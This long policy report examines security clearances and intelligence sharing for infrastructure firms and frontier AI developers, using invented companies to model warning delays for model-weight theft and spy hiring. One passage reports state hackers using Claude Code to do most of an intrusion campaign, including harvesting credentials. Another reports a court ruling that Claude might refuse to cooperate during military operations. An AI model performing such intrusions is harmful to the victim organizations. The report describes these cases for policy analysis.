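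Agencies probably have more intelligence that is useful to companies now than they did in 2018. They have since tracked Volt Typhoon through American infrastructure and briefed water utilities about a group that was tampering with their controls. But they still seem weak on the questions a particular industry would ask. A pipeline company might want to know which makes of compressor controls foreign hackers are studying, and an analyst who has never heard that question may not notice the answer in an intercepted message. In the defense law for fiscal year 2021, Congress called for a process to settle how the agencies responsible for each sector should identify its intelligence needs. The White House still listed that process as unfinished in May 2024.

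Some companies cannot use the threat intelligence they receive. Five of the seven outside bodies told GAO that money and staff were a problem, more than named any other. CISA officials gave the example of a company that spends its limited budget on replacing outdated, vulnerable equipment before it turns to information sharing. That is a sensible choice, since old equipment lets in many kinds of attackers and a classified report describes only one. A firm with 12 employees would get almost no use from a clearance or a better bulletin, because it needs someone to do the security work for it.

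Agencies are short of people too. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was sending out fewer alerts because it had less staff and money.

The answer therefore depends a lot on the company. For a small utility, the main obstacle is almost certainly its limited capacity to use intelligence. A large bank or power company has a security team that could use good intelligence the same day, so its bigger problems are the relevance of what it receives and the agencies' caution about sources. Clearances matter most at these larger companies, when the threat is specific and officials cannot safely rewrite the warning in unclassified form.

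### A classified network for companies

In 2018, Knake proposed a way to deal with several of these problems at once. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects intelligence that no company lawfully can, by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into adversaries' computers. The Defense Department already ran a classified network, DIBNET-S, on which defense contractors received intelligence about threats to them. Knake wanted DHS to run a similar network for companies in finance, electricity and other critical sectors.

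Corvane's threat analyst could use such a network to read the Secret report on the day it arrived, at a terminal in an approved room in her own building. She could check the next morning whether the unit had changed servers, but she still could not copy the address into Corvane's firewall.

Clearances were only part of Knake's plan. He wanted the government to clear the members of companies' cyber intelligence units first, starting with firms on the DHS list of infrastructure where an attack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. He would not have required chief executives or board members to hold clearances or even to be US citizens. Analysts make sense as the first group because they read threat reports every day and can tell which details matter. An occasional briefing is enough for a chief executive. A mid-sized operator like Corvane might not be on the DHS list.

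He also wanted to change what agencies collect. Companies would send their intelligence questions to DHS. DHS would check them and pass them to the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which would forward them to the NSA, the CIA and others. This was the more important half of the proposal, because a network is useful only if it carries relevant intelligence.

Knake acknowledged that about five million Americans already held clearances, and that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had shown what one of them could leak. He answered that the network should carry only what defenders need to know, with safeguards against insiders. A thousand more cleared analysts would add just 0.02 percent to the total, so the wider audience for each report is more of a worry than the number of clearances. An agency that shows the Corvane report to analysts at 50 companies has to assume that it may lose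 access to the mailbox, and would probably post something closer to the tearline.

Another objection was that new applicants would lengthen the backlog of clearance investigations. Knake proposed a trial in which DHS would rely partly on the background checks that companies already run on their staff. DHS also had to pay for each investigation. It could charge companies a fee but could not keep the money unless Congress allowed it, although it already collected more than $15 billion a year in fees for other services. Fees would work for a large bank but would deter companies that already lack money.

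Foreign ownership is a harder problem. Many infrastructure companies have foreign investors, which is a warning sign under the usual clearance rules. Some American chief executives also refuse the background check. Knake proposed letting the DHS Secretary decide which companies and people qualify. The rule for DHS's classified infrastructure program now gives the Secretary much of that power.

The last group of objections is about spying for business. The United States has long said that governments should not spy to help their own companies compete, and it made an agreement with China on this in 2015. Knake thought the government could separate stealing trade secrets from warning a company of an imminent attack, with DHS screening out requests unrelated to security. That distinction seems clear enough in a case like Corvane's. The wider mission also had a precedent, since intelligence agencies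 have long collected information on drug gangs. The more serious difficulty is that analysts who search for threats to pipelines must stop searching for something else, and Knake admitted that deciding what to drop would take considerable effort.

The later history of the defense network gives reason to doubt that the shortage of clearances is the main obstacle, because having a classified network did not guarantee companies a steady supply of classified information. IC OIG reported that the Defense Department shared no classified indicators with companies in 2023 or 2024, and it listed the department's contractor network only as an unclassified portal. GAO, however, wrote in 2023 that the department's Cyber Crime Center shared both classified and unclassified information, and that more than 1,000 companies took part. IC OIG and GAO may define sharing differently, or the classified sharing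 may have dwindled.

Companies without clearances may not have missed them much. A Council on Foreign Relations article acknowledged that the defense network's creators had expected its value to come from classified information, but that its real value had been collaboration among the participants. This is persuasive because the article supported creating a similar network for banks. Some of that collaboration may have depended on clearances, if people spoke more freely because the government had vetted everyone. But a company that mainly wants to exchange information with its peers could get much of the benefit from an unclassified group.

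Companies could not build a classified network on their own because, as Knake pointed out in *Could the Private Sector Build Its Own Classified Information Sharing Network?*, any network that carries classified information needs the government's involvement. His plan would also need another organization to forward the companies' questions, because the center that was supposed to do so appears to be gone.

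### The review that was due in June 2024

The Biden administration took up the same question in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023). The plan directed ODNI to work with DHS and the Justice Department on a review of how agencies share threat intelligence with infrastructure companies, and to evaluate whether more company staff needed clearances. Both were due by the end of June 2024.

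Under the strategy, officials were to work out when companies would need extra clearances to receive actionable intelligence, which implies that they would first try to declassify it. That order seems right, because cleared readers may pass on little of what they learn.

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (May 2024) still listed the review with the same deadline. It is unclear what ODNI concluded. The clearance numbers show no big expansion by the end of 2024. DHS's total for that year was higher than in 2023 but well below the 2022 peak. Six months may have been too short for a review to change the numbers, and ODNI has since lost staff and its cyber center.

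ODNI could also have completed the review by writing a memo, whether or not companies like Corvane received warnings any sooner. GAO found eight information-sharing initiatives in the plan, and none had a measure of results.

### The 2015 Act in late 2026

Congress has spent more than a year arguing over the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects companies that share threat information and has little to do with clearances. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a company that shares under the Act is safe from antitrust claims, keeps its legal privilege and trade secret protection, and does not expose the information to public records requests.

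The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress restored it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed a renewal on February 3 that ran to the end of September. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the renewal also covered the earlier lapse. The next stopgap spending law, signed in September, extended the Act to December 11.

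The first lapse tested how much companies rely on the protection. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the effect on sharing appeared limited. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change," though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it eventually did, so a permanent end to the Act could do more harm than a six-week gap.

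Industry groups say AI has raised the stakes. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), they argued that a lapse in the Act would endanger the Treasury's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse, in which companies and agencies work together to find and patch software flaws. Daniel wants Congress to update the Act's definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

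The House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not, as Starks (2026) reported in November in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not support a long extension unless it also limits government pressure on social media companies over what people post. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House text would also require the government to be able to share indicators in real time, consistent with the protection of classified information. Because of that qualification, an agency would still have to rewrite the Corvane report before sharing it.

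In early December 2026 the Act was days from expiring. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap funding bill as apparently inevitable, and previous stopgaps had extended the Act. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that the defense bill might fail for the first time in decades, and that negotiators were considering attaching it to the stopgap. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Paul would lose the committee chair. Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's most senior Democrat after its retiring leader, has co-sponsored a bill to renew the Act for ten years without changes.

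If Congress let the Act lapse for good, the inspectors general would presumably no longer have to report on it. Their next report is due in December 2027, and without it the 2024 count of company clearances could be the last one made public.

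## Who at a frontier AI developer could be cleared, and who would sponsor them?

Existing rules would let the government clear a few people at each frontier AI developer if they are US citizens and an agency agrees to sponsor them. Finding a sponsor may be the harder part. Several agencies now deal with AI developers, but the two directives on AI security that President Trump signed in June 2026 did not make any of them responsible for clearing developers' staff.

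Pellam, an invented developer, trains frontier models in San Francisco. Its chief executive and head of security are US citizens, its chief scientist is Canadian, and a foreign government's investment fund owns 8 percent of its shares. The head of security wants to hear what US agencies know about foreign plans to steal Pellam's model weights.

### Which agency could sponsor them

If Pellam sold its models for use on classified military networks, the Defense Department office that signed the contract could sponsor the company for a facility clearance. Pellam could then put forward the employees who need classified information for that work. Some developers already have contracts that might support this. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four American AI companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the department in July 2025. By May 1, 2026,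 the department had agreed to use models and services from eight tech companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems.

A contract helps the engineers who install the models more than the people who guard the weights. Need to know is usually limited to work under the contract, so an engineer cleared to maintain Pellam's model at a military base has no right to read a report about a foreign plan to copy it. Pellam's head of security would have a better chance of seeing the report if she were also the company's security officer for the contract. The Pentagon already sends threat reports to its contractors and has its own reasons to worry about the theft of a model its staff use, so an official there could probably justify showing her the report.

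DHS could instead treat Pellam as part of critical infrastructure. None of the 16 sectors is called AI. The nearest is information technology, whose sector risk management agency is CISA. Google and Microsoft clearly belong there because so many organizations run on their cloud services. A company that only trains models and sells access to them has a weaker claim, though it grows stronger as hospitals and banks come to depend on those models. DHS may not have to settle the question, because the Secretary can open the application process to people outside the sectors. A CISA official who nominated Pellam's head of security to the Private Sector Clearance Program would still have to explain how her job protects critical infrastructure.

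This is probably the simplest route for one person. Pellam would not need a facility clearance, so officials would examine her background but not the company's shareholders. But she would have nowhere at work to keep a classified document. DHS might be able to help by bringing Pellam into its classified infrastructure program. Under the rule in FindLaw, it would then have to coordinate with other agencies that have "an equity" in the company. A pipeline operator might have one or two such agencies, but an AI developer could have the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department, which might disagree about whether the company should receive secrets.

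An agency could also sponsor someone for its own reasons, outside both of these routes. The FBI investigates computer break-ins and can give company staff short-term access after an abbreviated investigation. In 2024 the Energy Department and Anthropic ran the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The people who ran the test must have held clearances, though they may all have worked for the government.

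The NSA is the most likely new sponsor. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from distillation attacks. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help with "personnel vetting," and offer technical support like that given to defense contractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, stresses that participation is voluntary. It is unclear whether the agencies had formed any partnerships by the deadline.

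"Personnel vetting" could mean something other than clearances, such as the NSA checking one of Pellam's job applicants against government records. That would help the company catch a spy but would not entitle anyone there to read a classified report. The AI Security Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies mostly through unclassified exchanges between analysts, and the partnerships may well follow the same pattern.

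The two civilian departments most involved with the industry have little experience sponsoring clearances. The Treasury leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Commerce Department tests frontier models, but the inspectors general found that neither had authorized clearances for company staff. A Commerce official who wanted to show Pellam something secret would probably have to ask another department to clear Pellam first.

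### Senior managers and foreign investors

To get a facility clearance, Pellam would need clearances for its security officer, its insider-threat official and its senior manager, who is usually the chief executive. A chief executive who is not a US citizen or who refuses the background check can therefore stop the company from getting a facility clearance. Other directors and executives can go without clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified material.

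A large company can avoid some of this by putting its government work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers and formally excluding the parent from access to classified information. This makes it easier to sell models to the military, but it helps much less with protecting the weights, because the weights and the people who guard them would probably stay with the parent.

Foreign investors complicate a facility clearance but rarely rule it out. Under the contractor rules, Pellam would have to disclose any foreign holding of 5 percent or more in a class of its shares, along with foreign debts and income. Officials would consider whether the fund could influence the company or gain access to classified information. If the fund had no right to choose a director, Pellam's board could usually satisfy the officials with a formal resolution barring the fund from classified material. If the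 fund could choose a director, the government would want a security control agreement, under which cleared US citizens on the board oversee the classified work.

A foreign owner with control of the company would face much stricter terms. It might have to hand most of its voting rights to cleared Americans, or accept limits on the company's access to Top Secret information. Pellam's fund owns 8 percent, which is far from control. But a developer that raises money every few months has to reassess foreign control each time, and an official may be slow to approve a company whose shareholders keep changing.

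Going public creates a similar problem. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and anyone abroad can now buy them. A listed company with a facility clearance has to watch for any foreign buyer who reaches the disclosure threshold, including one it never invited to invest.

### Staff who are not US citizens

Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for US citizens, but an agency with a compelling reason may give limited access to a foreign citizen who has special expertise. That access covers a specific program or contract, at a classification level no higher than the United States would release to the person's home country. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life.

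For contractors' staff, this limited access stops at Secret and excludes intelligence information. Pellam's Canadian chief scientist might be allowed to read a classified technical requirement in a military contract, but he could not read a report about a foreign plan to steal the weights he helped create. A Chinese or Iranian researcher would have almost no chance of being allowed to read either. A green card would not help, because permanent residents are still foreign citizens.

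Obama's provision for emergency disclosure does not depend on citizenship, so an official could in principle use it to warn the chief scientist if the defense of the homeland required it. It is doubtful that the theft of a commercial AI model would qualify, and an official could more easily warn one of the scientist's American colleagues.

The rule's effect depends on how many of the developers' researchers are foreign citizens, and the available figures are poor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* repeats a Newsweek count of 219 approvals for Anthropic staff between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 under the H-1B program, a common visa for skilled foreign workers. The count may include people who have left, and it omits permanent residents and staff on other visas. It also doesn't separate researchers from other employees, so it doesn't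 give the share of research staff who could never get a clearance.

The share of researchers who are foreign citizens may matter less than the citizenship of a few people at Pellam: the one who knows where every copy of the weights is stored, the one who can cut off remote access at any hour, and the one who reviews what departing employees downloaded. If the first is a foreign citizen, Pellam has to clear a colleague who knows less about the storage, and that colleague will have to ask him questions without explaining why.

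A company may also find it hard to separate people by citizenship at short notice. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for every customer to make sure it complied. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Export controls on a product are only loosely comparable to a clearance, but the case suggests that a developer could not quickly assemble a team of US citizens for secret work.

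### What access developers already have

Much of the existing contact between AI developers and the government consists of agencies testing the companies' models. That gives officials information about the companies, but the companies learn little about foreign spies from it.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the established testing. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed similar agreements in 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. PYMNTS calls the evaluations national security testing but does not describe them as classified. The developers' staff can probably take part without clearances, since they only hand over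 a model and discuss the results.

On June 2, Trump added a more secretive process through Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

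If the NSA director decided that Pellam's next model was covered, Pellam's engineers would want to know which of the model's abilities led to the decision. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," but part of the answer could be classified, and the order has no procedure for clearing anyone at Pellam to hear it. Officials could give Pellam only the result or sponsor one of its staff for a clearance. They would most likely choose an engineer who understands the tests. She would have a need to know about the benchmark, but Pellam's head of security would still have no access to reports about foreign hackers.

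The administration discussed the new framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it does not plan to publish the framework. During a review, officials are expected to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit access by the developer's own employees. Officials would have to decide which employees could still use the model, and a clearance would be an obvious test. Nolan does not mention clearances, and the companies may have attended simply because the White House invited them.

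Developers with models on classified networks have the closest contact with classified work. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on such networks, and some of its employees presumably needed clearances to support them. But published accounts give no number of cleared employees at any developer, so it is hard to tell whether they are a few installers or a large team that includes the people in charge of security.

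### Hiring from the CIA, FBI and NSA

Developers have also hired people who used to hold clearances. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its global head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) takes most of these details from a Financial Times report published on November 24.

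Former officials normally lose access to classified information when they leave the job, because access requires a current need to know. An agency would have to sponsor them again. Constantin does not say whether any of these people hold active clearances. Some may, for instance if they still advise the government, but a seat on a company's board or advisory council does not confer one.

Their experience is still valuable. Someone who spent two decades at the FBI knows which field office to call and what would make an agent treat a report as urgent, and can guess what a vague bulletin left out. A sponsor may also find it easier to justify clearing them, since agencies can accept or reinstate an earlier clearance under some conditions.

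But her duty of secrecy continued when she left the government, so she may not use what she remembers as freely as a company might hope. If she knows from her old job how a foreign service approaches engineers, she can design a good training course, but she cannot tell the class about a case that is still secret. Her knowledge also goes out of date. A CIA officer who left in 2025 would know nothing from classified sources about a plan that a foreign service made in 2026.

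### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer with good access can quickly lose much of it, as Anthropic did in 2026. The company had objected to the Pentagon using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the government keep its products out of contractors' work. By May, Anthropic was not on the list of companies whose models the Pentagon had accepted for classified systems.

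In August, a federal judge in California struck down the first designation of Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation," according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25, two of three judges at the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law required a bad motive on the company's part, but the appeals court decided that the second did not. It was therefore enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation.

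On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018. The supply chain risk designation, which had been upheld, was still in force in late November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption until the company wins.

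The designation excludes Anthropic's products and services from the Pentagon's supply chain, but it does not appear to cancel anyone's clearance, and the lawyers mention no effect on individual employees. The indirect effect could be almost as serious as cancellation, because a sponsor has little reason to renew a facility clearance or an employee's access once the contracts that justified them end.

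Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. But the company warns in its prospectus that Trump's order and the designation could cause material revenue losses, and that the government's view of it could affect its dealings with commercial customers and partners. Anthropic could also lose the classified access that can come with government contracts.

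In his June memorandum, Trump also told the defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason, so officials could keep warning a developer they had otherwise cut off. The agency head would have to report the exception in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days, which may discourage some from granting one.

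Other parts of the government kept talking to Anthropic after Hegseth's designation, and the company attended the August 4 meeting at the White House five months later. A developer that relies on the Pentagon alone for access would be more exposed to losing it, so Pellam would be wise to have its head of security cleared through DHS even if it also had a military contract.

The dispute also affects other companies that want to limit how agencies use their models. Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. They argue that agencies could use it to punish any company that falls out of favor, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If so, a developer's executives might hesitate to criticize an agency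 that also decides what they may read about threats to their company.

### Who gets into the room

Access can also be limited to a few favored companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework in August. Politico reported, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* repeated, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. The White House accepted their request to keep running comparison tests during development without interference. Smaller developers and those that publish their weights worry that customers will come to prefer models the government has approved.

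The complaint concerns rules for testing models, so it does not show that smaller developers miss warnings about spies. But the same large developers would probably get those warnings first, because they have contracts that can support a clearance, former officials who know whom to ask, and security teams that can act on the warnings. A company with 40 employees may have none of these, even if its model is worth stealing.

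Officials have some reason to favor the large developers, whose weights would be the most valuable to a foreign state. The framework reportedly leaves out models whose weights are public, and a company that publishes its weights has less to lose from theft, though it could still lose an unreleased model or its customers' data. A small company that keeps its weights secret is probably in the weakest position, because it needs protection but is unlikely to be invited.

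The agencies' staffing also limits how many companies they can deal with, and officials with little time will naturally call the biggest ones. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the year before June 2026 and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. Some of the agencies with important roles in Trump's directives had only a handful of people working on AI.

### Arguments against clearing more people

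Leaks are the most familiar objection. The number of extra clearances would be tiny, but AI developers are unusual places to put cleared people because foreign intelligence services already want to recruit their engineers. Anthropic has warned investors that state-backed actors may pressure its staff after they join. An employee who could hand over both the model weights and a secret report about the hackers trying to steal them would be an even more attractive target.

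That is a good argument against clearing a whole research department, but a much weaker one against clearing three or four people in security, whom the company has to trust anyway.

Secrecy would also restrict what cleared staff could say. People with access to sensitive compartmented information must submit related writing to the government for review before publishing it. Suppose Pellam's head of security learns at a classified briefing that a foreign service has copied a rival's weights. She could not tell her own engineers or a journalist, and she could tell the rival only if it had someone cleared to hear it. If she later testified to Congress in open session about how well the industry protects its models, she would have to leave out the theft.

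She might also avoid subjects she could lawfully discuss, because after two years of briefings it is hard to remember whether a fact came from a newspaper or a secret report. Saying nothing is safest, but the public would then lose a well-informed voice on AI security.

Critics of the August framework make a related complaint about rules that only the companies can see. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," wrote Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. Representative Lori Trahan wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency that the public can question. Five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of the framework, with a classified annex only if necessary. This complaint is stronger for safety rules than for threat reports, because the public has a good claim to know how the government tests a model but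 gains little from knowing the internet address of a foreign hacker's server.

Developers could limit the damage by choosing carefully whom to clear. If Pellam clears its head of security but not the researchers who publish papers and speak to legislators, those researchers can still speak freely. But they would not know what she knows, so they might tell the public in good faith that the company has seen no sign of foreign interest in its weights.

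Clearing more people might most help developers that already have government contracts, because they get sponsors more easily and their cleared staff may then learn what agencies worry about in time to win the next contract. But refusing to clear anyone at a new company would leave that advantage in place. CISA could reduce it by nominating one person from each developer whose model weights a foreign state would plausibly want to steal, whether or not the developer sells to the government. At a small company, that person might be the chief executive, who would then have to be careful about every public statement the company makes on security.

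## Could an intelligence warning reach an AI developer in time?

US agencies could probably warn an AI developer in time about a slow threat, such as a foreign agent applying for a job. A timely warning would be much less likely if hackers already had a working password, because they might copy the model before the agency had approved the warning's wording. In the public espionage cases, developers mostly caught the problem themselves, and there is no earlier private warning from the government in the accounts. Such warnings may not be rare, though, since a developer that received one might not be free to talk about it.

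### Adding up the delays

A warning passes through five stages. An agency collects the evidence, an analyst recognizes what it means and reports it, the agency that owns the source releases a version of the report, an official delivers that version, and the company acts on it. The warning prevents a theft if

collection + reporting + release + delivery + action < the time the thief needs

where both sides count from the moment the attack begins. An agency that learns of the plan beforehand has a negative collection delay. For Corvane, the invented pipeline company, it was about minus two weeks, which gave everyone else two weeks to work with.

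Agencies' official deadlines for the release stage are 24 hours for an urgent request and seven days for a routine one. The other stages vary much more. Closing one account takes minutes, but CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, warns that even developing the option to protect some model weights from state hackers could take years. A developer that needs years to build a defense has to hear about the threat long before there is a particular plot to report.

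The value of a warning also depends on whether the loss comes all at once. A thief who has copied half of a model's weights may have nothing he can run, so a warning can prevent the entire loss if it arrives even an hour before he finishes, but none of it after that. Someone who imitates a model by asking it millions of questions gains a little every day, so even a late warning helps.

### A password already in use

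Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a foreign unit logs in to a fictional AI developer, Pellam, with an engineer's stolen password and starts copying its newest model, which is two terabytes. Six hours later, an agency intercepts a message about the theft. An analyst takes six more hours to translate it and write a report, and the agency takes the full 24 hours it has for an urgent request. An FBI agent then spends two hours reaching Pellam's head of security, who closes the account within an hour. She finishes at midnight on Tuesday, 39 hours after the theft began. If someone had marked the request routine, the total could have been 183 hours.

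Whether she is in time depends on how fast data can leave Pellam's network.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Urgent warning (39 hours) | Routine warning (183 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Too late | Too late |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 5 hours to spare | Too late |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 17 days to spare | 11 days to spare |

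These numbers are invented, and an unrestricted data center connection would usually be faster than any listed here. But the example suggests that Pellam would gain more from slowing the thief than from speeding up the officials. Even if the agency released the report instantly, the warning would still take 15 hours, more than ten hours too long in the first row.

Pellam can do something about this without help from an intelligence agency. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) recommend software that detects attempts to extract a model and then restricts outgoing data, backed by hardware limits where the stakes are highest. They note that existing technical standards do not cover such limits, and they want pilot programs to test them. A limit would also give Pellam's own staff more time to notice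 the theft, so it would be useful even if no warning came.

A careful thief might also copy the weights over several weeks, because a sudden surge of outgoing data is easy to spot. That would leave more time for a warning.

The 39-hour estimate is optimistic in assuming that the agency intercepts the right message on the first afternoon. But officials can move faster when they have little to declassify, as the NSA did in 2022 when it warned a defense contractor within hours. Pellam's best hope is probably an existing working relationship with an NSA or FBI official who can call its head of security and tell her to close one account. A warning that depended on a scheduled briefing or a public advisory would come too late.

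The best-known case of state hackers and an AI developer involves a different kind of harm, the misuse of the developer's product. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic said that Claude had done most of the work, including collecting usernames and passwords inside the victims' networks. The company judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but no court has tested that attribution.

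Anthropic itself found the campaign in mid-September. It spent ten days working out how far the operation had spread while banning accounts, notifying victims and contacting the authorities. In this case the developer gave the warning. The hackers were after other organizations' secrets, and Anthropic did not report any attempt to steal its model weights.

The case still matters for the timing test because it suggests that an AI model can search a network for passwords at any hour and much faster than a person, which would reduce the time a thief needs. The agency's 24-hour period for urgent requests dates from 2012. Agencies could shorten the reporting stage by using AI to translate and sort intercepted messages. An official would still have to decide whether a warning would expose the source.

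### An applicant or an employee

Suppose a spy applies for a job at Pellam, gets an offer six weeks later, and needs another three months to earn access to anything valuable. The government then has about four and a half months to warn Pellam. Even if it took seven days to release a routine warning and appeals added another month, the warning could arrive well before he had that access. The more likely problem is that no agency knows he has applied.

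According to Constantin, the AI developer Anthropic told investors before it listed its shares in November 2026 that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In the sentence she quotes, Anthropic does not say who the applicants worked for or whether the company or the government recognized them first. They could have been North Korean remote workers, but they could also have been ordinary fraudsters who wanted a good salary.

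Power companies already have a partial remedy, since their information sharing center circulates false identities that such workers have used. AI developers could do the same. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and a list of false names would fit well under it. Such a list would catch only identities that somebody had already exposed, so a professional spy with a new one would get through.

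Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could check certain job candidates for AI developers, as it already screens transportation workers, and help monitor them after hiring. The vetting offered in Trump's June 2026 memorandum could work the same way. This would solve the collection problem, because Pellam would send the candidate's name to the government and no agency would have to guess which company he had chosen. An official could also answer without revealing anything about a source, and a reply that took a week would still arrive before Pellam made an offer.

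The weakness is that Pellam would have to trust an answer it could not examine. Suppose that one in every 2,000 candidates is a foreign agent, and that the check catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Out of 2,000 candidates, it would flag about 20 innocent people and an average of 0.8 agents, so if Pellam rejected everyone flagged, it would turn away about 25 innocent people for each agent it stopped. Many of them would probably be researchers with family or former colleagues abroad, because such ties look suspicious in government files. A company that rejected them in bulk would lose good researchers and could get into trouble under employment discrimination law.

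The government could reduce the damage by treating a flag as a reason for closer supervision instead of rejection. Pellam might then hire the person for work that doesn't involve access to the weights. That is easier at a large company than at one with 40 employees.

The most detailed case so far involves someone already hired. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in one of its conference rooms. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI said it used its own models to trace the device to one of its engineers. It fired him and told the FBI, which arrested him on October 9.

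The engineer is a 35-year-old Saudi national. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They allege that executives used the room and that he returned on October 5 to check on the device, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish report citing the BBC. After finding the recorder, OpenAI had installed a camera, which filmed him behind the television. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

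None of this has been proved, and the criminal complaint does not explain why the defendant wanted the recordings. No official has publicly linked him to a foreign state. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that the case showed "the lengths that people will go to" to supplant America's lead in AI, but he did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable. The defendant could have been working for a government, a competitor or himself.

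OpenAI found the recorder two days after he allegedly planted it. An outside warning would have had to arrive before September 28 to prevent the recording, and no published account suggests that any agency knew about him by then. If he was acting alone, there may have been no messages abroad to intercept.

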